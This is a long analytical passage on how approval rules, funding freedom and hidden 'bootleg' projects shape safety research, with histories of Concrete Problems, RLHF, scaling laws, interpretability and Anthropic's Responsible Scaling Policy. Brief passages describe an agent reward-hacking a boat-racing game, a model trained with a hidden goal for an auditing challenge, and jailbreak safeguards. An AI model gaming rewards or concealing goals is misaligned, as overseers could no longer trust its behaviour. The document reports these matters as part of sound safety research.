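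Control also affects what employees tell their managers. In the model, a researcher who works under a manager's authority gains from a better-informed manager only if β is higher than the researcher's effort, e. In the original example, β is 0.5 and e is 0.4, so the researcher gains by sharing information. If β fell to 0.3, the researcher would do better to keep quiet, because a well-informed manager would be more likely to overrule them. The information in the model concerns which projects are worth doing, but researchers could plausibly have the same reason to withhold early signs of a problem in an AI system, and safety depends heavily on managers hearing about those signs. A lab that often overrules its researchers on grounds they don't accept could end up hearing less from them.

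### One approval or two

In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers are either perfectly informed or know nothing, but most people who judge research are somewhere in between. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) assume that reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and study how their mistakes combine under different organisational structures. They compare a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can approve a project, with a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level.

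Suppose that a reviewer passes a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If either of two reviewers can approve, a good project fails only when both reject it, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The organisation accepts 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones. If both must approve, it accepts 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. Here is what happens to 100 proposals of which 20 are good, with a majority vote of three added for comparison:

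| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Result from 20 good and 80 bad proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 30% | 14 good, 24 bad |
| Either of two can approve | 91% | 51% | 18 good, 41 bad |
| Both of two must approve | 49% | 9% | 10 good, 7 bad |
| Two of three must approve | 78% | 22% | 16 good, 17 bad |

Which two-person rule is better depends on how much a good project is worth compared with what a bad one wastes. Moving from "both must approve" to "either can approve" adds about 8 good projects and 34 bad ones, so it is worth doing if a good project is worth more than about four times what a bad one wastes. That condition seems easy to meet for a two-week experiment, because most failures waste some compute and two weeks of somebody's time, while a success might change how a lab trains its models.

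A stricter approval rule works better for model releases, because a bad release could help someone cause serious harm, while wrongly holding back a good model mainly loses the lab money and time. If any one manager can approve a release, adding managers lets more bad releases through. With five managers who each make the same mistakes as before, 83% of bad releases go ahead. It is therefore consistent for a lab to let almost anyone start a safety experiment but require several people to agree before a launch.

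The committee in the last row does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of error, but it needs up to three reviews per proposal. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees and weighed the gains from extra evaluation against its cost. In the example, 100 proposals need 162 reviews under "either can approve" and 138 under "both must approve", where the second reviewer sees only the proposals the first has passed.

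The arithmetic also depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Two managers who trained in the same group and worry about the same launch may reject the same unfamiliar idea for the same reason. If their judgements always matched, a second approval would only add to the wait. A researcher turned down by one manager gains most from a second manager who thinks differently.

### Patient money for biologists

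In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to support three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and strongly advised Capecchi to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH awarded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put almost all the effort into the third project. The method worked, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

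Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, examined whether the terms of a scientist's funding make such gambles more common. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that funds "people, not projects". Its investigators typically received five years of support and could change direction whenever they liked. The first review was lenient, eminent scientists gave detailed criticism, and the institute gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding. The standard NIH grant typically lasted three years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew without results.

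Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on ordinary grants. HHMI had chosen scientists who already had better records, so the researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled them and compared how each group's output changed over time. They also dropped 49 people who had no reasonable match, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners.

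In the preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and of papers in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also moved into newer topics and repeated fewer of their old ones.

They also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier paper. This is some of the better evidence that the programme changed what people did, because if HHMI had only spotted rising stars, there would be no obvious reason for them to publish more unsuccessful papers. It also fits the possibility, raised at the start of this reference, that freedom improves a lab's best projects without improving the typical one.

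The study doesn't isolate the effect of freedom, because HHMI investigators also got time, tolerance of early failure, good feedback and larger budgets. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The selection panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the programme would scale easily, because it serves exceptional scientists and its feedback takes up the time of other exceptional scientists.

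The freedom was also conditional. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second, and the second review depended much more on what the scientist had achieved. The gap between the two groups took four or five years to appear. A lab that let researchers work on anything they liked but reviewed them every six months would copy only part of this arrangement, and might leave out the important part.

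### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The NIH also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for topics it has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to measure how much money it takes to move scientists away from their existing work. An algorithm scored how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier papers, and Myers looked at who applied.

Familiarity with a topic affected scientists' decisions to apply for funding much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists were far more likely to apply to a call if their past work was in the top percentile of similarity to it, an effect roughly 100 times larger than at the 80th percentile. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that shifting a scientist's research direction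 by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year.

One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, whose likely next projects include a dengue vaccine in monkeys or a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The fourfold increase corresponds to a change of about that size, which is much smaller than turning a virologist into a neuroscientist.

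Myers also compared the results of directed and undirected grants, and directed research did not do worse, which weakens the argument for letting people follow their interests. The 2018 abstract describes the costs and benefits of the two as similar. In the published version, Myers writes that the extra cost of targeted grants "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue them.

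The reasons for issuing the calls also count against equating freedom with originality. NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency had no active grants. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said the calls were also meant to support high-risk science, because it may do badly when reviewers judge unsolicited proposals. In these cases managers supplied unusual topics that the ordinary process, in which scientists propose projects and other scientists judge them, was filtering out. But direction from above can also neglect some problems. Coburn notes in *Why researchers change direction* that the move towards targeting particular diseases has left some with much more funding than others relative to the harm they do worldwide.

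The fourfold figure shouldn't be applied to AI labs. The NIH can't order a professor to study something else, so it has to pay enough to attract applications, whereas a lab can reassign an employee. Switching topics is probably also less expensive in some ways at an AI lab, because two researchers on very different topics may use the same cluster and much of the same code, while a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000. But switching still means losing expertise, and it still affects motivation. A researcher whom the lab moves against their will may do the new job adequately but save their best ideas for other work, or may leave.

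### Projects that employees hide

HHMI gave its scientists permission to explore, but many corporate engineers explore without permission, a practice that management scholars call bootlegging. *Don't cramp my style!* (Criscuolo and ter Wal, 2017) recounts the well-known case of the Post-it note, which began when an employee discovered the "wrong" kind of glue in 1968. The company abandoned the project, but the employee quietly kept working on it for six years, until a colleague helped find a use for the glue.

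Famous successes are poor evidence about the average hidden project, so *Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) studied bootlegging across the research staff of a large company. Imperial College London's *Multinationals are rich in R&D talent* puts the company's research and development spending at around $2 billion a year. Its technologists spent an average of 14% of their time on hidden projects, without management's knowledge. The company also rated employees who did more bootlegging as more innovative.

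Criscuolo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the link. Working in secret lets people explore areas that no official project covers, and it delays judgement until an idea is strong enough to survive it. The second reason fits Sah and Stiglitz's model well. If reviewers are bad at recognising a good idea when it is a month old and better at it when the idea is a year old, an employee who hides the idea for a year improves its chances of a fair review.

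It is hard to tell whether bootlegging causes better work. Able employees may finish their assigned work early and have more time to spare, so bootlegging may be partly a sign of ability. Criscuolo and colleagues tried to address this, but they studied only one company. They also found that the benefit was larger in units that were already innovative and where colleagues were bootlegging too. When the company was formalising its research process, people who increased their bootlegging became less likely to innovate. This last result may be the most relevant to frontier labs, which have been adding approval steps and access controls.

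*The nature of underground innovation*, a 2025 study of a multinational carmaker, found that some underground innovations remain permanently invisible to the company. It distinguishes projects meant to change company practices, projects that solve a problem in the employee's own job, and exploratory projects. A private fix can still help the employee who made it, but a safety test that stays on one engineer's laptop helps hardly anyone. For safety work, secrecy is therefore useful at most as temporary protection, much of which a budget like Pinchot's intracapital could also provide.

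### Who gets a fair hearing

How an employee's idea is received depends partly on where the employee works. *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation* (Reitzig and Sorenson, 2013) analysed innovation proposals inside a large consumer goods multinational and found that evaluators were biased towards ideas from people in their own division and facility.

Approval rules can increase or reduce this bias. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reviewer approves 80% of good ideas from their own unit and 60% of equally good ideas from outside it. If two such reviewers must both approve, 64% of insiders' good ideas are approved but only 36% of outsiders'. If approval from either is enough, 96% of insiders' good ideas are approved and 84% of outsiders'. A product engineer with a safety idea is an outsider to the safety team, and a safety researcher with an idea about training is an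 outsider to the training team. Both would benefit from having a second place to ask, and a long chain of approvals would hurt them more than it would hurt insiders.

ESMT Berlin, a business school, warns that selection panels with too many projects to screen at once tend to pass over novel ones, and suggests limiting how many each panel sees at a time. This appears to contradict Aghion and Tirole, whose overloaded managers approve almost everything. The difference is probably that a busy manager with one trusted team can approve work without thinking much about it, while a busy panel with money for five of fifty proposals has to turn most of them down. Unfamiliar proposals are the easiest to reject quickly. A lab that wants unplanned safety work should therefore check what happens to a proposal nobody has read, because overload helps such work if unread proposals go ahead by default but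 stops it if they wait for the next round.

### Where safety research differs

Much of the evidence in favour of freedom comes from fields where the best results provide most of the value. Biology, for example, gained more from gene targeting than it lost from forgettable papers. Some safety research is similar, since one good method for detecting deception could protect every later model. But a lab can still be unsafe because of a danger that nobody worked on. Excellent defences against biological misuse don't make up for having no defences against the theft of the lab's models.

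Free choice is a poor way to make sure every danger gets covered. Suppose ten researchers each pick one of ten equally important dangers, independently and at random. On average, nobody will work on about 3.5 of them. Real researchers don't choose at random, but their choices may well overlap more than this because they read the same papers and admire the same people. The gaps in the NIH's portfolio are the same problem on a larger scale.

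Timescales also differ. HHMI's investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead, while frontier labs can replace their leading model several times in a year. Safety research that produces results in 2031 may still be valuable, particularly if it applies to many kinds of model, but it can't do much to make the models released before then safer. A lab that expects danger soon has more reason than a medical charity to assign projects to its researchers, even if letting them choose their own would eventually produce better science.

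Managers will also find it harder to know whether freedom is working. Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates gain real authority when a company can measure their results well, because it can then reward results and leave the choices to them. They point to General Electric in the 1980s, which ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, while headquarters stayed closely involved in high-technology businesses whose performance was harder to measure. By that reasoning, managers should watch safety research closely, since they can't measure its progress with a sales figure or a death rate. But managers often know less than the researchers about which projects are promising, which is a reason to delegate. Outside reviewers of the kind HHMI used could help with both problems, if the lab can show them unpublished work.

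Failure does more harm in some projects than in others. A failed experiment on a model's internals wastes compute and a few weeks, much as a failed biology experiment does, and Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic supports letting many of these go ahead. A safety test that wrongly clears a dangerous model does far more harm than a paper nobody cites. A lab can let people start building tests freely while setting strict conditions for relying on them. Some projects are also risky from the start, such as deliberately training a model to be deceptive in order to study it, and these need a second approval before they begin.

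Labs can let some researchers choose their projects and assign the rest. In the example of ten researchers and ten dangers, suppose that five choose freely and a manager then assigns the other five to dangers that nobody picked. The expected number of neglected dangers falls from about 3.5 to 0.9. The second five would bear the switching costs that Myers measured, and they might do less inspired work than if they had chosen for themselves, but that is still much better than having nobody work on those dangers.

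## Which safety teams and research programmes did employees start?

Several well-known lines of safety research began when the labs had few safety staff and no agreed list of dangers for them to work on. Most of the people who started this research became prominent, and some now run companies, so their own accounts survive. They are fairly clear about who had each idea, but much vaguer about who funded it, who approved it and who could have ended it.

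### A paper that needed allies

In early 2016 Dario Amodei was a researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's deep-learning groups. In his earlier work on speech recognition, it had bothered him that a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe an American perfectly, then do terribly with a British or Indian accent and give no sign that anything was wrong. He also disliked that people discussing AI safety talked about utility functions and incentives in terms too abstract to act on, as he told Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Machine-learning researchers largely thought the subject was about machines rising up against their makers.

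Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to give those researchers something to work on. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. It sets out five research problems:

- Avoiding side effects: a system with a narrow goal may damage things the goal doesn't mention.
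- Avoiding reward hacking: a system may find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
- Scalable supervision: people can't check every action, so a system may fill the gaps in their feedback wrongly.
- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error may do harm while it is trying things out.
- Distributional shift: a system may fail when the world differs from its training data, as the speech recogniser did with accents.

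OpenAI researchers soon saw an example of reward hacking when they trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race.

The paper's main argument was that each problem has a harmless version today and a dangerous version later. Researchers could therefore test solutions on games and household robots, then update them as systems became more powerful. Amodei admitted to Wiblin that this might fail, because future systems could be so different that the early work would amount to ordinary machine learning. He thought it was still worth trying, since in that case nobody could have done useful safety work so early anyway.

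Years later, in a video Anthropic published of a conversation among its co-founders, Amodei recalled working on the paper to put off another Google project, which he had since forgotten. Another speaker, presumably Chris Olah, the only other co-founder among the authors, called it "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. He spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

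The same speaker thinks the list has not held up well and that these probably weren't the right problems, but he values the paper for establishing that there was something real to take seriously. That mattered in 2016 because, as another co-founder recalled, past disappointments had left AI researchers wary of ambitious claims, and people who doubt that AI could become powerful have little reason to worry about it. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so sceptical engineers could no longer dismiss the subject as something only outsiders cared about.

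Amodei and Olah proposed the paper, and much of the work on it was done during Google working hours, perhaps without the company noticing. The 20 researchers had no formal power to approve it, but their support would have made it awkward to refuse. Amodei's manager could probably have stopped or delayed it by asking about the other project. The paper is close to an example of autonomous initiative, although a laboratory that employs people to write papers already gives them some choice over what to write. The paper also needed no compute, which must have made it much easier to start.

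### OpenAI's first safety team

Amodei moved to OpenAI around July 2016, a few months after it opened. A year later, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems* with him. A third person was due to join within weeks. Amodei told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted anyone could do concrete work on it yet.

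OpenAI's safety team clearly fell within the company's existing strategy, although one of Anthropic's co-founders describes it as the team that Amodei "started". According to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, OpenAI's founders asserted that AI might be the most dangerous invention in history, and they set up a non-profit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. Amodei's initiative was in deciding what the team should work on, a choice that OpenAI had delegated to him.

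The team's first major result was a way of learning goals from human preferences, which it published with DeepMind in June 2017. Training by trial and error needs a score. A program can easily check who won a game of chess, but nobody can write a formula for a good conversation. The researchers had the system learn the score instead:

1. The agent begins by acting more or less at random.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
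3. A second neural network learns to predict which behaviour the person would prefer.
4. The agent practises against that network's predictions, then returns with new clips for the person to compare.

In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. The technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In its profile *Paul Christiano*, METR, which tests AI models, credits Christiano with leading the research. But three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, including Jan Leike, who had built prototypes there, and Shane Legg, one of its founders. The accounts don't record who approved the project at either lab, though approval at DeepMind can't have been very hard to get with a founder among the authors.

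Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that RLHF was a natural step that people would probably have taken at some point, so his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration". He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company.

### Safety researchers who built bigger models

RLHF works best on a model that can already do something worth judging, and in 2017 language models could barely hold a conversation. Anthropic's co-founders, most of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, say this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", which means training larger networks on more data with more compute. Another reason they give is that many people feared a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate, and a language model would have to absorb much of what people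 leave unsaid. They also thought that forecasting AI's progress would make people take safety seriously, and they say this is why the scaling research took place inside the safety team.

That research produced the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. A lab could use them to estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. Such estimates are at least as useful for building more capable models as for warning about them.

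The founders seem to have had the safety motive at the time, rather than inventing it afterwards. When Amodei explained RLHF to Wiblin in 2017, his examples of goals too complicated to write down were carrying on a conversation and being a good personal assistant. By 2019 he was saying he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss their values with.

Scaling then spread beyond the small team where it began. Amodei's researchers worked on GPT-2 with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model and was not on the safety team. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to go up in smaller steps. Sam Altman and OpenAI's other leaders backed Amodei, and he soon became a vice-president.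 Their support and the project's use of the whole supercomputer made scaling company strategy. In Burgelman's terms, it had passed through strategic context within about three years.

### Did their safety work speed up AI?

Critics of this group think it did more to speed up dangerous AI than to make AI safe. They argue that the group's safety motive made scaling respectable to people who might otherwise have opposed it, and that RLHF made the resulting models pleasant enough to sell. The researchers also published their methods. DeepMind put more resources into language models after GPT-3 appeared, and researchers at Google and Meta began asking their managers for similar projects.

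The critics also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same thing, because they argue that nobody else was doing it at the time. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models, but its executives turned down a proposal to pool the company's compute and train one giant model. They changed their minds only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

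In 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's general view was that people had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that this also made it easier to build safety into the final system. Anthropic's co-founders now call their version of the argument a "race to the top". They argue that a developer has to be in the market to show that a safe model can also be competitive, and that its success gives rivals a reason to copy its precautions. Inside OpenAI, Amodei had also argued for building GPT-3 as fast as possible without releasing it immediately, so that the lab would be ahead of everyone else and could use that lead to work on safety.

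Whether a push to scale helps safety research depends largely on how it changes the time between the first models worth studying and the first really dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety researchers do one unit of useful work a year on weak models and three on strong ones. Without the push, strong models arrive in year 8 and dangerous ones in year 10, so researchers complete 14 units in time (8 × 1 + 2 × 3). If the push brings both dates forward by three years, they complete only 11 (5 × 1 + 2 × 3). They complete more than 14 only if the gap between the two dates grows from two years to more than three, or if seeing strong models draws many more people into the field.

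The founders' best argument is about using a lead, but the record on that is not encouraging. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, soon after describing it in public. There is a better case that strong models attracted people to safety research, which grew greatly in the following years, but no one can tell how much of that growth would have come later anyway.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Google's and Meta's executives held out until ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nearly two years after Amodei's group had left. The group is therefore not solely to blame for the boom, but ChatGPT depended heavily on the group's two main contributions, large language models and RLHF. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that his work might accelerate progress "a little bit", but that the effect was probably minor. That was reasonable for a two-person team teaching agents to play Atari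 games, but no longer fitted a team training the largest language model in the world.

Anyone who discounts the harms of this work because it was inevitable must also discount its benefits. If RLHF was coming anyway, as Christiano believes, then its inventors brought forward both the safer behaviour and the commercial success by the same amount. Equally, if critics are right that nobody else would have scaled language models for years, the group deserves more credit for giving safety researchers realistic systems to study, whether or not that was worth the danger.

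### One research question at three labs

Chris Olah has spent most of his career studying how neural networks do things that no human knows how to program. He had no degree and, at first, no employer. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to spend two years on their own projects. He began with 3D printers and switched to machine learning after about a year. Like the biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded, he was free to change his plans. In a 2021 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the fellowship's endorsement helped him more than the money, because adults who had opposed his choices accepted them once somebody had paid for them.

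Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, then took Olah on as an intern for two years at Google Brain, which had about 30 people. Olah helped with other projects, but he mostly tried to find out what was going on inside neural networks. Many of his early attempts didn't work.

In 2015 Olah's colleague Alex Mordvintsev discovered the technique that became DeepDream, and Olah dropped his other projects to work on it. DeepDream adjusts an image, rather than the network as in training, until chosen parts of the network respond more strongly. The result roughly shows what those parts have learned to detect. When the researchers did this for barbells, they found that the network was partly detecting the arm attached to one.

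DeepDream's strange pictures became famous, but Olah says the excitement lasted only a month or two and didn't help his research much, because he and his colleagues didn't yet understand what they had found. They later developed the idea into a much clearer tool called feature visualisation. Early sales helped the ventures Burgelman studied get larger budgets, but DeepDream's popularity did not have that effect.

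After a few years, Olah wanted to build a group around his own approach and publish its notes as it worked. His manager and Dean were very supportive, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. Olah moved to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team, which tried to work out the algorithms inside neural networks piece by piece. He left at the end of 2020 with the group that founded Anthropic, where he continued the research, according to 80,000 Hours.

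He pursued nearly the same question throughout these years, but gained more power to do so. At Google he relied on people willing to keep extending his internship. At OpenAI he led a team that others had agreed to fund, and at Anthropic he was one of the founders.

Neel Nanda found Olah's research, later worked for him at Anthropic and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the host estimated that interpretability had grown from a handful of people to possibly hundreds in about five years. Nanda thought a full understanding of neural networks had been the right aim, but said it "just hasn't worked out very well". He doesn't expect interpretability to ever guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

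Nanda was much more positive about practical tools. In one test, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with an interpretability tool won easily. Nanda is also enthusiastic about probes, simple statistical tests that can detect with little computation whether a model is representing a request as harmful. But probes are much older than Olah's kind of interpretability, so they can't be credited entirely to his programme. A cautious manager who doubted in 2015 that anyone would fully understand a large network would have been right so far, but if that manager had ended the research, safety teams would probably have fewer useful tools today.

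### Programmes that began at the top

Constitutional AI is one of Anthropic's best-known safety techniques and, by its founders' account, one of the company's first big research ideas. Co-founder Jared Kaplan had discussed it with Amodei for some time. A colleague remembers that it "sounded incredibly crazy at the time" when Kaplan said they would just write a constitution for a language model and this would change all of its behaviour.

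They gradually simplified their complicated first versions until the method relied on answering multiple-choice questions, which models already did well. Developers write down a set of principles, and a model judges which behaviour fits them better. Those judgements provide the training target, as a person's choices between clips did in 2017, but without needing a person for every comparison.

Kaplan and Amodei could provide the staff and compute themselves. According to the same founders, Anthropic's safety framework also started as a conversation involving Amodei.

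DeepMind's safety research had a mandate even earlier. Rohin Shah, who leads its work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), told Wiblin in December 2025 that safety was one of the reasons Demis Hassabis founded the company, and that it had an AGI safety team well before Shah joined. He added that DeepMind "didn't need to have it" and was spending money on safety that it could have saved. Shah's account of the company's beginning is second-hand because he wasn't there, but Amodei said in 2017 that both OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams.

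Although a mandate from the founders doesn't show who chose a team's early projects, it makes the team less dependent on one champion. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in another interview that he unexpectedly became head of DeepMind's interpretability team when the previous lead stepped down. The position already existed and somebody had to fill it. Olah, by contrast, had to find a new place to do his research when he outgrew the old one.

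The founders of both DeepMind and OpenAI made safety part of the mission. At Google Brain, by contrast, Amodei and Olah had to persuade their colleagues that safety was a serious subject.

### Who could have said no?

Nobody describes a veto in any of these cases, so the last column of the table is an inference from people's positions.

| Case | Who proposed it? | Who paid? | Who approved it? | Who could have stopped it? |
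|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | Amodei and Olah, as researchers | Google and the other authors' institutions, in working hours | Google, at the latest when it announced the paper | A manager who wanted other work finished |
| OpenAI's first safety team | Amodei, under the founders' mission | OpenAI's donors | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders |
| Learning from human preferences | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | Both labs | Unrecorded | Either lab, by withdrawing its staff |
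| GPT-3 | Amodei, as a research leader | OpenAI, using Microsoft's supercomputer | Altman and other leaders | Altman and other leaders |
| Interpretability at Google Brain | Olah, as an intern | Google | Dean and Olah's manager, informally | Whoever extended the internship |
| Interpretability at OpenAI | Olah, as a team lead | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders |
| Constitutional AI | Kaplan and Amodei, as co-founders | Anthropic | Kaplan and Amodei | The other co-founders, or the board |
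| DeepMind's safety team | The founders, or early staff under their mission | DeepMind | The founders | Top management |

Only *Concrete Problems* and Olah's research at Google Brain clearly began with people who had neither a senior position nor a safety mandate. Both needed little more than a few people's time and, in Olah's case, a modest amount of compute. Every project that needed a permanent team or a large cluster had a founder or senior manager behind it, or a mission that already included safety. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that employees started fewer of these programmes than the informal stories imply. Employees did often choose the direction of work that somebody else had already agreed to fund.

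### The projects that left no story

Most of these accounts come from people whose projects succeeded, which affects both what they remember and why they tell it. Anthropic itself published the co-founders' conversation, and the co-founders have an interest in describing scaling as safety work because the company's whole approach depends on combining the two. Critics know how things turned out, so they may exaggerate how easily anyone in 2019 could have predicted ChatGPT.

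Older records help to check these memories. In a 2017 interview, Amodei explained *Concrete Problems* in terms of confusion in the field and did not mention putting off another project. Both explanations could be true, but someone relying only on that interview would describe a deliberate campaign, and someone relying only on the later conversation might describe a happy accident.

The accounts of OpenAI need particular care because several witnesses left in a dispute. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos about Altman compiled by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who both later founded rival companies. *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a passage of The New Yorker's investigation saying that Amodei discovered a contract clause allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from mergers. Altman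 denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Their memories differ even about a written contract, so their recollections of why OpenAI built GPT-3 are unlikely to settle that question.

Failed projects are even harder to study, because hardly anyone is asked about them. One exception is Universe, an OpenAI platform that Wiblin happened to ask about in the summer of 2017. It let agents play thousands of browser games by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Amodei was excited about using it to study safety, because researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and see how badly it behaved. But the browser connection made the many copies of the agent run out of step with one another, which caused more trouble for the learning algorithms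 than anyone had expected. By July 2017 OpenAI was winding the project down and trying to build a simpler replacement.

Other failures are recorded only as early stages of work that later succeeded, such as Olah's first attempts at Google or the complicated versions of constitutional AI. If Olah had given up in 2014, there would have been no interview in which to mention his early attempts.

This makes it impossible to work out a success rate from the famous cases. If employees at one lab started 10 safety projects and employees at another started 100, and four at each lab succeeded and became well known, the two labs would have equally impressive histories despite success rates of 40% and 4%. The second lab might still have made the better choice if its failures used few resources, but nobody could tell from the success stories.

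The missing records also distort any comparison with assigned work. People notice when an assigned project fails because it usually has a budget, a manager and perhaps a public announcement, whereas an engineer's abandoned experiment may leave only a folder. To correct some of this, a lab could list every request for compute or model access for an unplanned safety project, including the ones it refused. It could then check what became of them a few years later, though the list would still miss employees who decided it wasn't worth asking.

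## Who came up with the labs' safety frameworks?

Safety frameworks are easier to trace than abandoned experiments, because labs publish them with dates and version numbers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Several people who worked on the RSP have described where the idea came from. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed much less about the origins of theirs.

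### From one cap to many thresholds

In a published conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Dario Amodei dates the idea to late 2022, when he discussed it with Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI and was running the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They first considered capping the scale of AI models until researchers had solved certain safety problems. But it seemed strange for a lab to stop at a single point and later start again, so they replaced the cap with a series of thresholds. At each one, the lab would test its model for dangerous capabilities and tighten its safety and security measures.

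They also thought a third party should launch the idea, because other companies would be less likely to adopt a competitor's policy. Christiano then designed the policy, and many features changed along the way. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on how such a policy would operate inside the company.

Christiano worked on the design with ARC Evals, ARC's team for testing AI models, which later became the independent organisation METR. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with the team in 2023 to "develop and pitch the basic idea". He wanted the policies to be a forcing function, a commitment or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. A company that had publicly called certain safeguards necessary would be embarrassed not to have them in time. He also hoped that governments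 could later turn tested company practices into law, and that the policies would help people agree on which capabilities were dangerous.

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. Amodei and Christiano had started with a cap, so either the purpose changed within a year or the people involved wanted somewhat different things. The METR post that introduced the idea even suggested an escape clause for when less careful developers were racing ahead and every other remedy had failed. A company could then continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that scaling was no longer safe.

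### What the first version required

Anthropic (2023) organised version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. If a model has the capabilities specified for a level, the lab must have that level's safeguards, so people call these "if-then" commitments. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its leading model at the time, as ASL-2.

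One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what they could do using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also counted if it could gain this ability through further training and tools that cost less than 1% as much as its original training. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic promised:

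- Security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and that even a state would find the theft expensive.
- Protection against misuse, including automated detection, controls on use by Anthropic's own staff, and a time limit for responding to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.
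- No release until expert testers had tried thoroughly to get catastrophic help from the model and found no such risk.

If its ability to build bigger models ran ahead of its safeguards, Anthropic would pause scaling or delay releases.

A lab can't test a model continuously during training, so the model might cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that passes at 90 units is next tested at 360, where it triggers the tests before reaching 600.

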